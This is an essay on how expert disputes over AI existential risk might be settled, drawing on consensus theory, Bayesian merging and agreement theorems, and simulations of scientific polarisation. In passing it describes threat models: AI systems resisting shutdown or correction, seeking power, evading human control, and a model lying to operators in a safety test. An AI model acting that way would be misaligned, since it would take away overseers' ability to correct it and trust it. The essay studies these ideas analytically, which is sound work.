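# Whether academic debate can settle disputes about AI risk, and when experts come to agree

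## What it means for experts to settle a dispute, and what is disputed about AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Some of the most decorated scientists in the field take a one-in-ten chance seriously, while at least one who shares their prizes considers the scenario overblown. Meanwhile, governments have to decide whether to act. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) point out in *Why They Disagree* that advocates of evidence-based AI policy have called for study and deliberation about the risks. Some proposals would delay the stricter measures until experts agree. How reasonable that is depends partly on what expert agreement consists of and partly on what the experts disagree about.

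### Consensus, convergence and closure

Consensus is a state in which nearly all the relevant experts accept a claim, so a scientist can dissent from a consensus without ending it. Dellsén says in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that no single number marks the threshold. A split of 51 to 49 is only a bare majority, but requiring 100% would rule out the reported 97% agreement on human-caused global warming, which most people would call a consensus.

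Experts can agree on a probability without agreeing on a yes or a no, which matters for AI risk because people mostly argue about it in probabilities. Dellsén defines a "credence-consensus" roughly as a high enough proportion of a group holding probabilities within a reasonably small margin of a single number. If almost every AI researcher put the chance of extinction between 8% and 12%, they would have a credence-consensus, though none of them would believe that extinction was coming.

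Convergence means that differing opinions move closer together, whether or not they reach consensus. Two camps whose estimates start at 1% and 60% and end at 5% and 40% have converged, though they are still far apart.

A dispute reaches closure when a community stops treating the question as open, for whatever reason. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), calls closure "an outcome, not a process", and notes that a controversy can end without reaching a final resolution or the truth.

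Experts can agree on a wrong answer for decades, as they did about the number of human chromosomes. In 1921 the biologist Theophilus Painter concluded that people have 48, although he remarked two years later that he could find only 46 in the clearest ones. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, reports that 40 or more studies backed the figure of 48 during the following 33 years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan grew cells in culture, used a drug to collect them in mid-division, spread the chromosomes out with a dilute solution and counted 46. Another team confirmed the new number immediately. The question was simple and biologists had repeated the observation dozens of times, but their earlier methods were not good enough to give the right count.

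### How controversies end

Much of the vocabulary for describing how experts settle disputes comes from *Scientific Controversies*, edited by Engelhardt and Caplan (1987). Its case studies include the supposed cancer drug Laetrile and the safety of nuclear power. The contributors found that ethical, economic and political interests shaped these debates along with the facts.

The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin counts a dispute as a scientific controversy only if substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. He distinguishes three ways a controversy can end, which Vallverdú (2005) sets out in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*. Resolution comes from evidence and argument, closure from an outside factor such as a new law, and abandonment from the participants losing interest or dying. McMullin's use of "closure" is narrower than the usual one, which covers all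 three endings, whatever the reason the argument stopped.

Beauchamp's chapter in the same volume has five types:

- Sound argument closure. One side produces an argument or a result good enough to end the matter, as Tjio and Levan did. Vallverdú adds a shabbier variant, in which authorities copy someone else's finding without checking it. Within 72 hours of the American ban on the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow, with no tests of their own.
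- Consensus closure. Enough of the participants accept that the results so far will do, though nobody has a decisive argument.
- Procedural closure. The parties run through a set of steps that someone designed in advance for ending the dispute, and when the steps are complete the dispute is over. The losers may be as unpersuaded as before.
- Natural death closure. Researchers drift off to other problems. The theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers went this way in the mid-twentieth century. The usual story blames one large study from 1954, but Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the literature of the preceding decade and found that researchers had already given the theory up. It came back in the 1980s, and it was right.
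- Negotiation closure. The parties strike a deal that serves their interests, scientific and otherwise.

According to Vallverdú, the sociologist Allan Mazur goes further, arguing that a public controversy over science closes once the political system has settled on a position, whether or not the scientists have resolved anything. A policy of waiting for the experts to finish could therefore end for several reasons, and only a sound argument gives direct grounds for thinking the answer is correct. Consensus gives weaker, indirect grounds. Dellsén writes that it is often the best guide a layperson has, though scientists have sometimes reached it for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

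Academic debate is supposed to produce sound arguments through peer review and open discussion. In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, often anonymous, who look for faults and advise the editor to publish it, ask for changes or reject it. Open discussion includes published replies, attempts to repeat a result and arguments at conferences. Šešelja (2026) writes in *Scientific Disagreements* that scientists should treat a rival view as a potentially serious challenge and keep up a critical correspondence with those who hold it. Editors, she writes, should invite commentaries from opposing camps and never exclude authors merely for belonging to one.

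AI risk has had less academic debate than the amount of public argument about it suggests. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the case against existential risk mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, with hardly any scholarly publications that developed it systematically. This is awkward for both sides, because experts had not scrutinised most of the sceptics' arguments and few academics had challenged the papers warning of catastrophe.

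### The separate claims inside "AI risk"

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential" for extinction, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord also counts permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia. A person could consistently put the risk at 2% under the first definition and 10% under the second. People also mix up two routes to disaster: accidents and human misuse of AI (a terrorist group designing a pathogen, say), and AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests. Most of the argument is about the second route.

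The shortest version of that argument, given in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first would be false if technical barriers stopped progress or governments banned the research, and the second might be false because powerful systems had harmless goals or people could reliably catch and disable the dangerous ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out a longer version by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Its premises are that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion; that some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend and will seek power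 to achieve them; and that humanity will permanently lose control of its future as a result.

Between them, these versions contain five claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

The first dispute is about how capable AI will become, and when. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a system able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, so its progress could keep accelerating. Sceptics expect AI's abilities to level off, or to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep pace.

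Experts also dispute whether such systems will acquire harmful goals. It is hard to specify exactly what one wants, and a system may learn a goal that matches its designers' intentions during training but departs from them afterwards. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any final goal, so a system may pursue them whatever its final goal is. The usual reply is that animals evolved a survival drive because they had to survive, whereas engineers design AI systems, so there is no reason to expect these systems to have one.

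People might still control an AI system with a bad goal by noticing the goal and correcting it. The worry is that a capable system would resist, since being shut down or given new goals would not help it achieve the goals it has. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

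Even an uncontrolled system would have to defeat human resistance. People who believe it could do so cite superhuman planning, persuasion and skill at finding weaknesses. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, expects defenders to have AI too, including personal assistants that block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

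The last claim is that society will respond too late or too weakly, for instance because each company fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first.

Each of the five mixes claims that researchers can test today with forecasts about unprecedented events, and most also involve a value judgement.

| Claim | Open to evidence now | Forecast without precedent | Where values enter |
|---|---|---|---|
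| Capability and timing | What current systems can do and how fast they improve | Whether and when AI surpasses the best humans at tasks that confer power | Hardly at all |
| Harmful goals | How trained systems behave in tests and in use | Whether far more capable systems will seek power for unintended ends | Which goals count as harmful |
| Control | Whether engineers can detect and correct faults in today's systems | Whether their methods still work on a system smarter than they are | How much remaining risk is tolerable |
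| Defeat of resistance | How weak present cyber and biological defences are | Who would win such a contest | Whether losing power without dying out is a catastrophe |
| Society's response | What governments and companies have done so far | Whether they will act in time | What to give up for safety, and which present harms can wait |

The bottom right-hand cell contains what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from misinformation, biased systems and loss of privacy. This is largely a dispute about priorities, since someone could make the complaint while accepting that the risk is real.

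Breaking the dispute into separate claims also partly explains why the camps are so far apart. The overall risk is the probability that all five claims hold, which is found by multiplying the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance arrives at about 33%, while someone who gives each a 50% chance arrives at about 3%. Their totals differ tenfold, even though they would seem to disagree only mildly on any single question.

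These calculations can give estimates that are too low or too high. A chain describes one route to catastrophe and omits others, such as misuse, so its estimate can be too low. The survival-story method adds up the probabilities of the ways humanity might survive and treats the remainder as the probability of doom. Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the list of stories may be incomplete. Some futures with many superhuman systems at once do not fit the list well, so the method may overstate the danger.

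### Who holds what

Here, "concerned" describes people who put the risk high and "sceptical" those who put it low. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* collected concerned experts' positions as of September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, thinks a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control are "on the horizon" and that nobody should deploy them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die.

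LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the takeover risk overblown. The Washington State broadcaster TVW quotes him saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She also doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions able to keep control of it.

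The labels are imprecise. Hinton's 10% is far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and LeCun worries about who will own the technology. The two sides also agree that the percentages are unreliable. LeCun calls them gut feelings, and Hinton has said on CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess".

Koçak and colleagues studied what optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree about, using several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. They compared 106 pessimistic conclusions with 87 optimistic ones and found roughly 7,500 pairs that contradicted each other. In these pairs they looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the other differences were resolved. On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present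 facts, and 11% were about values. The share for present facts was half what their share of the premises would predict.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the tally weights arguments from 2018 and 2026 equally, even though AI changed greatly in between. Speakers also left over 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, the pattern is plausible, and the comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy illustrates it. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether countermeasures, which have a long history of catching up with new threats, could do so when a threat allows no second try.

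Four further differences between the two depend on the first, the speed of arrival. That makes it a good candidate for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. But a person's argument can depend on a premise that isn't their real reason for believing the conclusion. If LeCun lost the point about speed, he might find that he held his view for another reason.

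Koçak and colleagues are hopeful about disagreements of this sort because evidence can update forecasts, and research and critical tests can narrow causal disputes. The difficulty for AI risk is timing, since several of the decisive causal claims are about systems that nobody has built, and the critical test of whether people can control a superintelligent system may be to build one. Until then, people's views depend heavily on their priors, the probabilities they gave to the claims before seeing the evidence. With no earlier cases to count, reasonable people can have very different priors.

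One way around this is to ask superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. This record is useful, but it covers only questions that have already resolved, and none of those were about human extinction.

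## The conditions under which disagreeing people converge

People who start from very different priors can still end up agreeing, and mathematicians have worked out several sets of demanding conditions under which they must. The dispute over AI risk violates most of these conditions, some much more severely than others.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a person should change a belief when evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, so odds of 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

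odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged, a larger ratio raises them, and a smaller ratio lowers them.

Suppose a concerned person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%, typical figures for the two camps in one experiment on debating AI risk. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, a ratio of about 208. Both then learn of something alarming, which they agree is 208 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by 208. The sceptic's odds rise to 0.25, or 20%, where the concerned person began, and the concerned person's odds rise to 52, or 98%. Both have applied the rule correctly and moved in the same direction,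 but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 78.

A second finding of the same strength narrows the gap again. Reassuring evidence narrows it faster. If both people see evidence that is 25 times more likely if no catastrophe is coming than if one is, their estimates drop to 1% and 0.005%.

| Evidence seen, starting from the priors | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
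| None | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 58 times likelier if a catastrophe is coming | 94% | 6.5% | 87 |
| 208 times likelier if a catastrophe is coming | 98% | 20% | 78 |
| Two separate findings of 208 | 99.99% | 98% | 2 |
| 25 times likelier if no catastrophe is coming | 1% | 0.005% | 1 |

The concerned person's odds are 208 times the sceptic's in every row, because multiplying both people's odds by the same amount doesn't change the ratio between them. Their percentages converge only when both approach 0 or both approach 100. Anyone who judged the debate by the percentages after the first alarming finding would wrongly conclude that it had polarised the pair.

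Reassuring evidence brings these two people within a percentage point of each other at a likelihood ratio of about 25, while alarming evidence has to reach about 82,000. If the evidence came as independent findings, each twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, five reassuring findings would be enough, compared with seventeen alarming ones. This difference between reassuring and alarming evidence arises because both people start below 50%, and one of them starts very close to zero.

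Each of them can also work out in advance how likely they are to change their mind. Under Bayes' rule, a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. The sceptic can therefore assign at most a 0.6% chance to ever seeing evidence that would justify raising their estimate to 20%. Even the concerned person thinks a good test would probably be reassuring, since 20% is well below half. So a policy of waiting until the experts agree relies mostly on the evidence being reassuring. If it is alarming, agreement will take much longer, and that is when waiting does the most harm.

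Two people could agree to within a percentage point on the chance of extinction and still want very different amounts of regulation. Estimates of 1% and 0.005% would meet Dellsén's definition of a credence-consensus if the allowed margin were one percentage point. But with eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a 0.005% chance is an expected loss of 400,000.

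### Watching the same evidence for long enough

In the example, the evidence arrived in one or two big pieces. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people with different priors who instead observe the same stream of data indefinitely. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, both can be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will merge. *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture from QuantEcon, works through the proof.

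The argument is based on the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far. With enough data, this ratio settles at a fixed positive number. Once it stops changing, neither person finds new data more surprising than the other does, so they must be making the same forecasts.

The condition about ruling things out is essential, because if one person is certain of something the other is certain is false, they can disagree completely forever. In the odds form, odds of zero stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can therefore learn that it is real, but one who calls it impossible cannot.

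Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts of the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. But total variation distance, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the whole future sequence, is still 23 points, down from 99 at the start.

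A coin can be flipped 600 times, but there is only one human civilisation, and it will either lose control of AI or keep it. Smaller things do repeat, such as test results, accidents and years without a disaster. Concerned and sceptical researchers who watched these for long enough should come to forecast them about equally well. But the theorem guarantees agreement only about these repeated observations, so the researchers could agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about extinction.

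Years without a disaster are weak evidence, because most concerned people expect the catastrophe to come from systems more capable than today's, so they also expect quiet years now. If a quiet year were 1.2 times more likely in a world where no catastrophe is coming, and each year counted as independent evidence, the pair would need 18 quiet years to reach the factor of 25.

### Exchanging opinions

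In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Aumann (1976) considered people who share a prior but have seen different evidence. He proved that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other have common knowledge of their estimates once they tell each other what they are.

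The proof starts with all the possibilities consistent with what is common knowledge between Anna and Ben. Whatever Anna has privately seen within that range, she must assign the same probability, since otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. Her average over the range is therefore that probability. The same goes for Ben. Because they share a prior, their averages over the range must be equal, so their probabilities are equal too.

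Anna and Ben can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as in this card version of an example from Aumann. One of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, lies face down, each equally likely, and Anna and Ben each estimate the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. The card is the 1. A dealer has told Anna whether the card is from the low pair or the high pair, so she knows it is 1 or 2 and says one half. The dealer has told Ben only whether it is the 4, so he knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and says one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they can still disagree because Ben doesn't know whether Anna knows his. He can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Anna would be wondering whether Ben had been told it was the 4.

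*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two such people can reach agreement by telling each other their estimates. Ben announces one third, which makes it public that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, Anna would now know that by elimination and drop to zero, but she repeats one half. From her repeated answer, Ben concludes that the card is 1 or 2, and he moves to one half too.

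The two economists proved that if the number of possibilities is finite, this back-and-forth always ends in agreement after finitely many rounds, though it can take any number of rounds. They constructed cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round, when they agree.

Each person uses the other's figure to work out what the other must have seen. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that this isn't haggling, since nobody splits the difference. Econlib quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call a person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

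Two people can exchange probability estimates without learning the evidence that would settle their question. In the review's simplest example, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two numbers match. Each says one sixth, whatever they rolled, and repeating the estimates tells them nothing more. If Alice instead says "I rolled a six", Bob immediately knows whether the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, because if the dice were even slightly unfair, each number would lead to a different estimate, which would reveal the roll. People can't work out a colleague's evidence from an estimate of 17.0% in this way. The reviewer recommends sharing observations and analysis, which seems right for AI risk, where a percentage alone could come from almost any combination of beliefs about capability,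 goals and control.

*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite list of alternating opinions, however erratic, could be the opening of a perfectly rational conversation that ends in agreement, as long as nobody claims complete certainty. For every such list, there is a shared prior and a set of private information that would produce it. An outsider with only the transcript therefore can't show that the speakers were irrational. So years of unmoved estimates don't prove that either camp is being stubborn. The result also means that nobody can use the agreement theorem to predict how long a real debate will last.

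The weak point of Aumann's theorem is its assumption of a shared prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He thought this evidence was inconclusive, because they might suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. In the debate over AI risk, each camp says this about the other.

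A good part of the gap between 20% and 0.12% probably comes from different priors rather than from information that only one side has. People inside AI companies see unpublished results, but the camps don't divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. Hinton and LeCun have worked in the same field for decades and have had much the same literature to read, so it is hard to believe that either has private evidence strong enough to change the odds by a factor of 208. In his paper, Aumann saw the point of Delphi studies, in which experts revise anonymous ratings over several rounds, as long as the experts are implicitly trading information. If their priors just differ, he saw no sense in reconciling the numbers.

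### Disagreeing about what the evidence means

All the calculations so far assumed that the two people agree on the likelihood ratio. Suppose they disagree about what it means when a model lies to its operators during a safety test. The concerned person considers the lie ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, so their estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 71%. The sceptic thinks the testers practically invited the lie, and that a field which catches such behaviour early is in good shape. The sceptic therefore considers the result twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming, and lowers their estimate from 0.12% to 0.06%. Their disagreement has grown, because the ratio between their odds has risen from 208 to 4,160. In the earlier example, the percentages moved apart but that ratio stayed the same.

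Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a small doubt about how to read the evidence can cause more than a small disagreement in the end. In their model, two people watch an endless public series of signals to find out whether the world is in state A or state B. The standard model assumes that each person knows how often each signal occurs in each state, but here they are very slightly unsure.

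In one version, with made-up numbers, the first person expects 70% of the signals to favour A if A is true, give or take half a point, and the second expects 72%, with the same margin. Both also assign a tiny probability to the signals being meaningless. If the long-run figure turns out to be 70%, the first person becomes almost certain of A, while the second, who did not expect that figure, concludes that the signals are meaningless and returns to their prior belief. If the two began with probabilities of one third and two thirds for A, they remain at least a third apart for ever, whatever the long-run figure. Even beforehand, each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

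Acemoglu and colleagues argue that more of the same evidence can reasonably reverse its meaning. In their example, most people will suspect a secret weapons programme if inspectors find radioactive residue at three sites in a country, but will start to suspect that the instruments are faulty if inspectors find it everywhere.

The theorem shows only that, for any standard model, some vanishingly small doubt can produce lasting disagreement. Other small doubts are harmless. In one family of examples, the outcome depends on how fast a person's probabilities fall away from the expected frequency. If they fall steeply, as in a bell curve, the two people still come to agree. If the tails are fatter, so that large surprises are more probable, the two people may not agree. The economists also found that views can come very close for a long intermediate period, then separate once the finer details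 of the data begin to matter. So a few years of convergence among AI experts would be welcome but wouldn't guarantee further convergence.

Agreement on likelihood ratios is probably the assumption that fails most badly in the AI dispute. How strongly a lying model suggests catastrophe depends on a theory of why models lie and what happens as they become more capable. Koçak and colleagues found that causal claims of this kind made up the largest share of root disagreements between optimists and pessimists. Researchers can ask both sides to write down their likelihood ratios before a test, which at least stops anyone from explaining the result away afterwards. They have no similar remedy for differences in priors.

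### Distrust between camps

Most scientists never examine most of the evidence for what they believe. They rely on colleagues, and according to Dellsén, this may be why a field can reach consensus quickly on a complicated question. A few specialists work it out and the rest take their word. This fails if scientists don't communicate or don't trust each other, or if the specialists disagree. People outside the AI field who look to its Turing Award winners for guidance on AI risk find Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other.

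O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated how distrust affects a research community. Between 2 and 20 scientists choose repeatedly between two treatments. They all know that the old one works half the time. The new one is better, but the scientists start with random opinions about whether it is. In each round, those who favour the new treatment try it a number of times, and everyone sees all the results and updates by Bayes' rule. Communities like this always reach consensus, usually on the better treatment and occasionally on the worse.

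The two philosophers then changed one thing. The further apart two scientists' opinions are, the less each believes the other's data. When Ian reports a result to Jill, she weighs two possibilities:

Jill's new belief = (her belief if the result is real × her confidence that it is real) + (her belief if it is not real × her confidence that it is not)

Jill ignores Ian altogether once their probabilities are far enough apart, and a distrust setting determines how far that is. At a setting of 2, for example, she ignores him when they differ by more than 50 percentage points.

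Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulated communities ended permanently split, 40% agreed on the better treatment and 10% agreed on the worse. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the results depend on which settings one tries. In one run-through, two scientists start out 60% and 30% confident in the new treatment, then see a good result for it. The first rises to 88%. The second, who slightly distrusts the source of the result, rises only to 45%. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second will discount the next result even more. When distrust was too weak to cause a permanent split, consensus still took two or three times as long.

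The simulation is motivated by the real dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can outlast a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment, while most believe the lingering symptoms have other causes. Both groups treat patients, read the same journals and want to relieve suffering. But the majority regards the minority as quacks, and is suspected in turn of serving insurers and industry. In the simulation, the community splits even though nobody is biased or corrupt.

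Applied to AI risk with a distrust setting of 2, the model implies that people who put the risk at 20% and 0.12% would still learn from each other, since they are only about 20 points apart. Someone at 99% would be too far from either for that to happen. On this account, the two moderate camps have more to gain from talking than their reputations suggest, and near-certainty on either side harms the exchange more than ordinary disagreement does. The model is too simple to support these conclusions firmly. Two researchers may also distrust each other over a single premise even when their overall risk estimates are close.

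Distrust is sometimes deserved, as when scientists discounted the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most others', rather than distrusting people for their conclusions. For Lyme disease, they propose bringing in a neutral group to review the evidence, in the hope that each side will trust people whose views are closer to its own than its opponents' are. A neutral reviewer of AI risk would be harder to find, because most people who know enough to review it have taken a position or work for a company that has.

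### Agreeing too soon

A community can also converge too easily. In the basic simulation, which includes no distrust, a run of bad luck with the new treatment can push everybody's confidence that it is better below 50%. Then nobody tries it again, so no new data come in to correct the mistake, and the community stays in sincere agreement on the worse option.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) examines two ways a scientific community can preserve useful disagreement for a while. The community can limit how much information scientists receive about each other's work, so that one misleading result doesn't reach everyone at once. Alternatively, some scientists can start with extreme beliefs and keep working on a theory that looks unpromising. If the community does both, the disagreement never ends. Stubborn minorities are therefore useful up to a point, but the model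 provides no general way to find that point in a real dispute.

Zollman's historical example of too much communication leading a field astray was the 1954 study usually blamed for ending research on the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. The gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method unsuited to detecting the kind responsible. But Radomski and colleagues found that the theory was already out of favour by then. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, others had failed to repeat their results, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. The mechanism is still plausible, but it has no confirmed example, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better one.

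Other modellers are similarly cautious about such results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a related simulation of scientists who like to agree with their neighbours, describes its findings as showing how polarisation could arise. Many of these findings change with the model's settings.

Experts could agree too early about AI risk in either direction. If nearly all of them decided that the danger was negligible, few people would fund the tests that might reveal it, and the evidence could arrive only once capable systems were in wide use. If nearly all of them decided that advanced AI was too dangerous to build, nobody would build it or learn whether they had been wrong. The second mistake could deprive people of a great deal of medicine and wealth, but they could reverse it by starting to build, whereas they might not get the chance to reverse the first.

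## When a minority view may be dismissed

Zollman's simulations suggest that a stubborn minority can keep a scientific community from settling on the wrong answer. But some minorities never change their minds, so a government that waits for every qualified expert to agree may never act. It needs a way to tell when it can act despite the remaining disagreement.

Scientists can dismiss a view by concluding that it is false, by no longer answering its supporters, or by no longer funding research into it. Each needs a different justification. A physicist who gets weekly letters from people claiming to refute Einstein may stop replying without having found the mistake in the latest one. A health agency may pay to test a theory that it thinks is probably wrong, because many lives would depend on it if it were right.

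### What agreement proves

The usual reason for calling a minority view false is that nearly all the experts reject it. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that later science will almost certainly not overturn a claim if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a plain fact, provided that they form a large, international and diverse community. An outsider could measure that agreement with a poll, but would first need a list of the relevant scientists, and people disagree about who belongs on the list for AI risk. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but they may be no better than security specialists or economists at judging whether society could contain one.

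In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) asks what best explains an agreement among experts. They may agree because they know the answer, but they may also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because they have chosen to hide their differences. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that without a united front they would lose the subject to physicists, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

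Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- Shared standards. The experts mean the same things by their terms and accept the same rules of evidence.
- Independent lines of evidence. Different methods appear to give the same answer.
- Social diversity. The people who agree include, for example, both public and private employees, and both liberals and conservatives.

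A consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The old agreement on 48 human chromosomes was weak on independent evidence, because the repeated counts used similar methods. Diversity matters even when the evidence looks varied. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, backed by population studies, animal experiments and laboratory work, all paid for by tobacco companies.

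The historian of science Naomi Oreskes looks more at how the experts reached agreement. Her checklist in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) covers whether they brought different perspectives and methods to the question, whether dissenters had ample opportunity to make their case, and whether the community is open to new information, able to criticise itself, and demographically diverse. Miller used to object that a good process can still produce a wrong answer, but now treats the two approaches as complementary.

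Separate studies can be less independent than they look. In 2025 Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, urged policymakers to say "convergence of evidence" instead of "scientific consensus", partly because opponents can discredit a consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree. The anthropologist Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, doubts that the new phrase would help, because researchers in one field tend to have the same advisers, funders and reviewers, and so choose similar tests. This is a fair worry about AI safety research, a young field with few large funders.

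The pattern of opinion can give a clue about whether experts judged independently. Dellsén argues that large but incomplete agreement is normally a better sign of truth than unanimity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 experts judge a true theory separately, and each has a 95% chance of accepting it. All 100 will accept it only about 0.6% of the time. Suppose also that one expert community in ten simply follows its leaders, and that such a community ends up unanimous nine times out of ten, whether or not the leaders are right. Then more than 90% of unanimous communities will have followed their leaders. A few dissenters can therefore be reassuring, because they suggest that the experts judged for themselves.

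Dellsén also gives more weight to a consensus when the same experts still argue about related questions. Climate scientists disagree about the precise mechanisms of global warming, which suggests that they aren't just copying each other when they agree that people are causing it. By the same reasoning, agreement among AI researchers on the chance of a catastrophe would carry more weight if they still disagreed about timing, goals and control.

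Even well-founded agreement may not apply to the system in question. In 1986 radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in north-west England, and radiologists confidently but wrongly predicted that caesium levels in the vegetation and lambs would soon fall. Miller explains that their model was based on alkaline clay soils, which lock caesium in place, whereas in Cumbria's acid peat the plants kept taking it up again. AI researchers could likewise agree, on excellent evidence, that people can control today's systems, and still be wrong to expect the same of much more capable ones.

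### The case for keeping dissenters

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion people want to silence may be true, or may contain part of the truth. He thought silencing even an entirely false opinion does harm, because people who never have to defend a true belief soon forget the reasons for it.

Mill was writing about society at large. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), sets out four norms for a scientific community:

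- Venues. Critics have recognised places to publish, with roughly the standing of those for original research.
- Uptake. People respond to criticism, and change their views when they can't meet it.
- Public standards. Both sides appeal to some standards that they share.
- Tempered equality. Scientists judge an argument on its merits and don't let power or status decide the matter, though they may still recognise differences in expertise.

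The AI dispute has fallen short on venues, since sceptics have made their case mostly outside academic journals.

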